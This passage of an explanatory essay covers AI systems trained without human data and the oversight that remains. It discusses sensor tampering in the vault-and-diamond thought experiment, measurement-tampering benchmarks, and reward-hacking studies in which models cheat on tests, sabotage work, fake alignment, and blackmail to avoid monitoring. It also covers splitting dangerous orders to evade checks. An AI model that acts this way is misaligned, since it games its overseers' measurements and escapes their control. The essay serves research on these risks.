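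He also gives a reason why human data might make a system safer. A language model learns to write what people write, so it picks up some of their ordinary decency along with everything else. An agent that only observes people learns what they do without gaining a reason to do it. If it sees somebody queue for ice cream, it learns that queuing leads to ice cream, but this gives it a reason to queue only if it already wants some. Similarly, it could learn that people help each other and still not care whether anyone gets help.

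Byrnes concludes that kindness in a powerful agent of this type would almost certainly be an act. His argument shows only that learning about people does not guarantee concern for them, and it leaves open what such an agent would want. Nobody has built one capable enough to test his conclusion.

In *Foom & Doom 2* (2025), Byrnes adds that the problem is hard because developers write reward functions in code, not natural language. One possible response is to use a language model as the reward function, since it has learned that "health" means more than steps on a tracker. Byrnes thinks a learned reward function would only change how the agent exploits it. Using a language model would also bring human data back into the system. An agent could learn to act without any human text, but developers would lose their most detailed description of what people value.

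### The diamond and the camera

*Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report from the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit research organisation, describes a more general version of the tracker problem. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, imagine an AI that operates a vault to protect a diamond. It chooses its actions as follows:

1. A prediction model receives the camera's recent images and a possible sequence of actions. It predicts what the camera will show afterwards.
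2. A second model, which has learned from human judgements, scores the predicted video.
3. The AI searches through many sequences of actions and carries out the one with the best score.

The best-scoring sequence of actions might keep the diamond safe, or it might let a thief take the diamond and put a picture of it in front of the camera. Either way, the video shows a diamond, and the actions may be too complicated for people to tell which happened.

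More cameras would help up to a point. If five independent cameras each miss a theft 10% of the time, all five will miss only one theft in 100,000. But that calculation does not apply to an AI that searches for actions that make all five pictures look good. Christiano and colleagues think it is dangerous to rely on adding more and more sensors to protect the diamond from the vault's own AI.

Watching for longer may not help either, just as it could not show whether the lever controlled the lamp or the reverse. *Easy to Catch a Liar, Hard to Clear an Honest One* (2026) describes a game with two buttons, only one of which pays a point. If the scorekeeper's reports suddenly reverse, either the buttons have swapped or the scorekeeper has started lying. To tell which, a player needs another source of information, such as a result that somebody has verified independently.

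The prediction model might be such a source, because it can predict a false picture correctly only by using the fact that something has interfered with the camera. Christiano and colleagues therefore propose training a "reporter" that uses the prediction model's internal activity to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" People can train the reporter on simple cases where they know the answer.

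Two very different reporters would pass this training. An honest reporter translates what the prediction model has inferred into human terms, while an imitative reporter predicts what a person would conclude from the video. They give the same answers in simple cases, but the imitative reporter will say that the diamond is safe whenever the video would fool a person. Human labeling errors also favor the imitative reporter during training. If people label 990 of 1,000 training examples correctly, the honest reporter matches 990 labels, but the imitative reporter can match all 1,000.

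This translation might be especially hard for a system that had learned without human data. A language model already links many of its internal representations to human words. A system trained only on sensor readings would have no words for a diamond or a theft, so people would have to teach the reporter those links with labelled examples.

### Detecting false measurements

In *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering*, Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues (2023) turned the diamond story into an experiment. They wrote a program in which a vault is a list and the diamond is an object in it. A robber and a protector each run a few lines of code, and then three measurements check the vault's shine, its hardness and whether its printed contents include the word "Diamond". In some cases the diamond is gone, but the code has made all three measurements positive.

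The team trained a model to predict the measurements, then tried to identify the false positives without using the true answers. One method used cases where the measurements disagreed, which suggests that something interfered with at least one of them. The researchers trained a simple classifier to recognise signs of interference in the model's internal activity, then applied it to cases where every measurement was positive.

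The researchers repeated the test with stories about an AI that had to make a profit, a text-editing task, and programs that had to pass a set of tests. The best methods beat simple alternatives on every dataset except the programs, but none did as well as a classifier trained on the true answers. The failure on programs matters most because that dataset was closest to a problem developers already face. This is early evidence from small models, and the researchers created the false measurements themselves instead of training an AI to produce them.

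All these methods need cases in which people are sure nobody has tampered with the measurements. Roger and colleagues suggest collecting these while an AI is still imitating human demonstrations, because people can understand what it is doing then. A system that started by learning from its own trials would never go through this stage, so its developers would have to find such cases another way.

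### How reward hacking affects other behaviour

*RH-Detect* (2026), a benchmark that combines eleven datasets, describes reward hacking as getting a high measured reward without completing the intended task. In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that models which learned to cheat in the company's real coding environments also began to behave badly elsewhere. According to *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, the models cooperated with malicious users, sabotaged work and pretended to be better aligned than they were. Three measures helped: preventing the cheating, giving the models varied safety training, and telling them during training that the cheating was acceptable, which is called inoculation prompting.

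Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, reproduced the main result with Llama 3.3, an open 70-billion-parameter model. They gave it 103 programming problems with deliberately incorrect tests, so an honest solution would fail. The instructions included hints on how to cheat, such as ending the program before the tests ran. The model soon cheated nearly 100% of the time.

The team then measured misbehaviour in unrelated situations. In one, the model could use blackmail to prevent a company from installing a system that would monitor it. In another, it could frame a colleague for breaking financial rules. A Claude model judged the responses, and the overall score averaged ten such measures. Scores rose as the model learned to cheat, but not in training runs where it never learned to.

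With inoculation prompting, the model still cheated, but its other behaviour was about as good as that of models that never learned to cheat. The researchers also tried to change the model's attitude before this training began, using about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way to find faults. The model came to approve of reward hacking and defended this view when challenged. But after it learned to cheat, it scored between 0.37 and 0.55 for misbehaviour across four runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 across five runs without the documents or the prompt. The model's stated views were therefore a poor predictor of how later training would change it.

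Other studies have found weaker effects. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (2026), Golechha, Black and Bloom repeated the Anthropic experiment at the UK AI Security Institute with four open models. The models reliably learned to cheat, but wider misbehaviour appeared only in some runs and tests. According to Jose and Stastny, the institute's team found no measurable benefit from inoculation prompting. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), a version of OpenAI's o3-mini that had learned to cheat on programming tests scored 0% on the main test of misalignment, although it became more deceptive about its use of tools.

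Human text may be part of the cause. Jose and Stastny suspect that pretraining teaches a model to associate cheating with bad character, so a model that learns to cheat also takes on other bad traits. A system that had never processed human text would lack this association, and might exploit a faulty tracker without becoming more willing to blackmail anyone. But it would still exploit the tracker, and developers could not use inoculation prompting on a system that didn't understand language.

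### The checks that remain

Each of the five kinds of human contribution listed in the first section gives people some control. For each one, the table shows what people would lose if a system no longer needed it, and the most useful check they would still have.

| What people stop supplying | What they lose | Main remaining check | Its weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content | The ability to search and filter what the system learns | Choosing its goal and approving its environments | The system may discover what a filter would have removed |
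| Labels or ratings | Judgement of individual answers | Testing the verifier or sensors that replace the raters | Tests may miss the plans that a stronger system finds |
| Tasks and environments | Approval of what the system practises | Restricting its access to networks, sensors and laboratories | It may do dangerous work with equipment that seems harmless |
| Goal or reward | The ability to decide what counts as success | Evaluation before release, and control of computing power | People can reject the system but may be unable to correct it |
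| Machines and sensors | The ability to disconnect the system | None that people control | People would depend on the system's willingness to stop |

The checks become less precise further down the table. A text filter can remove one dangerous subject and leave the rest of a system's knowledge intact, whereas cutting the power also stops everything useful the system does. People are therefore less likely to use the later checks, especially when the evidence of a problem is uncertain.

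Goal setting is a powerful check because developers can change a reward without understanding everything the system has learned, but they would still need to verify the outcome independently. In the health example, a doctor could examine a random sample of users each year, as long as the results did not affect the assistant's reward and the assistant could not influence them.

Approving environments and controlling access to laboratories matter most for dangerous knowledge that a system could discover through experiments. A laboratory can check what a customer wants to make, as many companies that sell synthetic DNA already do. These checks work better when a single order is enough to show the danger. A system that split a dangerous experiment into twenty harmless-looking orders, each placed with a different supplier, might pass every check.

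An evaluation before release is less useful for an agent that never stops learning, because it measures the agent only as it was on the day of the test. AlphaGo Zero went from random play to beating a champion program in 36 hours, so an annual evaluation could miss large gains in ability. Developers could freeze a system's learning between tests, but they would lose much of the benefit that Silver and Sutton expect from continuous experience.

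People can control a system's computing power without understanding the system, which makes this control a useful last resort. It works only while the system runs on machines whose owners are willing to disconnect it.

### What disclosure law covers

Outsiders can apply some of these checks only if they know how a company trained its system. The European Union's AI Act requires companies that sell general-purpose models there to publish a summary of their training content. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) applies this requirement to all types of data and every stage of training, so it includes sensor recordings, simulated data and data that a model produces by acting. Data that a model receives during use counts only if the model learns from it, so an agent that learned continuously from a wearable tracker would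 be covered.

Companies only have to describe most sources in general terms and choose from three very broad size ranges for each type of data. They do not have to reveal the mixture. For synthetic data, they must name or describe the AI models that produced it. A simulator based on ordinary physics equations is not an AI model, so a company would probably mention its output only in a general description of other sources.

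According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, companies must update a summary every six months if they train the model on new data, or sooner if the change is significant. Since August 2026, the Commission's AI Office has been able to fine companies that do not comply up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

A system that learned without human data could fall outside these rules. A company doesn't have to publish a summary until it puts a model on the European market, so it could train a model and use it internally for years without publishing one. The Commission's guidelines treat the ability to generate language, or to turn text into images or video, as a sign that a model is general-purpose, so a very capable system that produced only robot movements might not qualify as one.

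California's AB 2013, which took effect in January 2026, has a similar gap. It requires developers of generative AI to publish a high-level summary of their training datasets, including the types and approximate amount of data. Sensor recordings would count, but the law applies only to systems that generate content such as text, images, video or audio. Developers must also disclose whether they use synthetic data, which the law defines as artificial data that is made from "seed data" and has similar statistical characteristics. Games that a program plays against itself, starting from random moves, have no obvious seed data, so they may not fit this definition, although a developer might still have to list them as a dataset.

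Neither law requires a company to publish its reward function. The maker of a health assistant could comply with both without revealing that the assistant was rewarded for steps recorded on a tracker.
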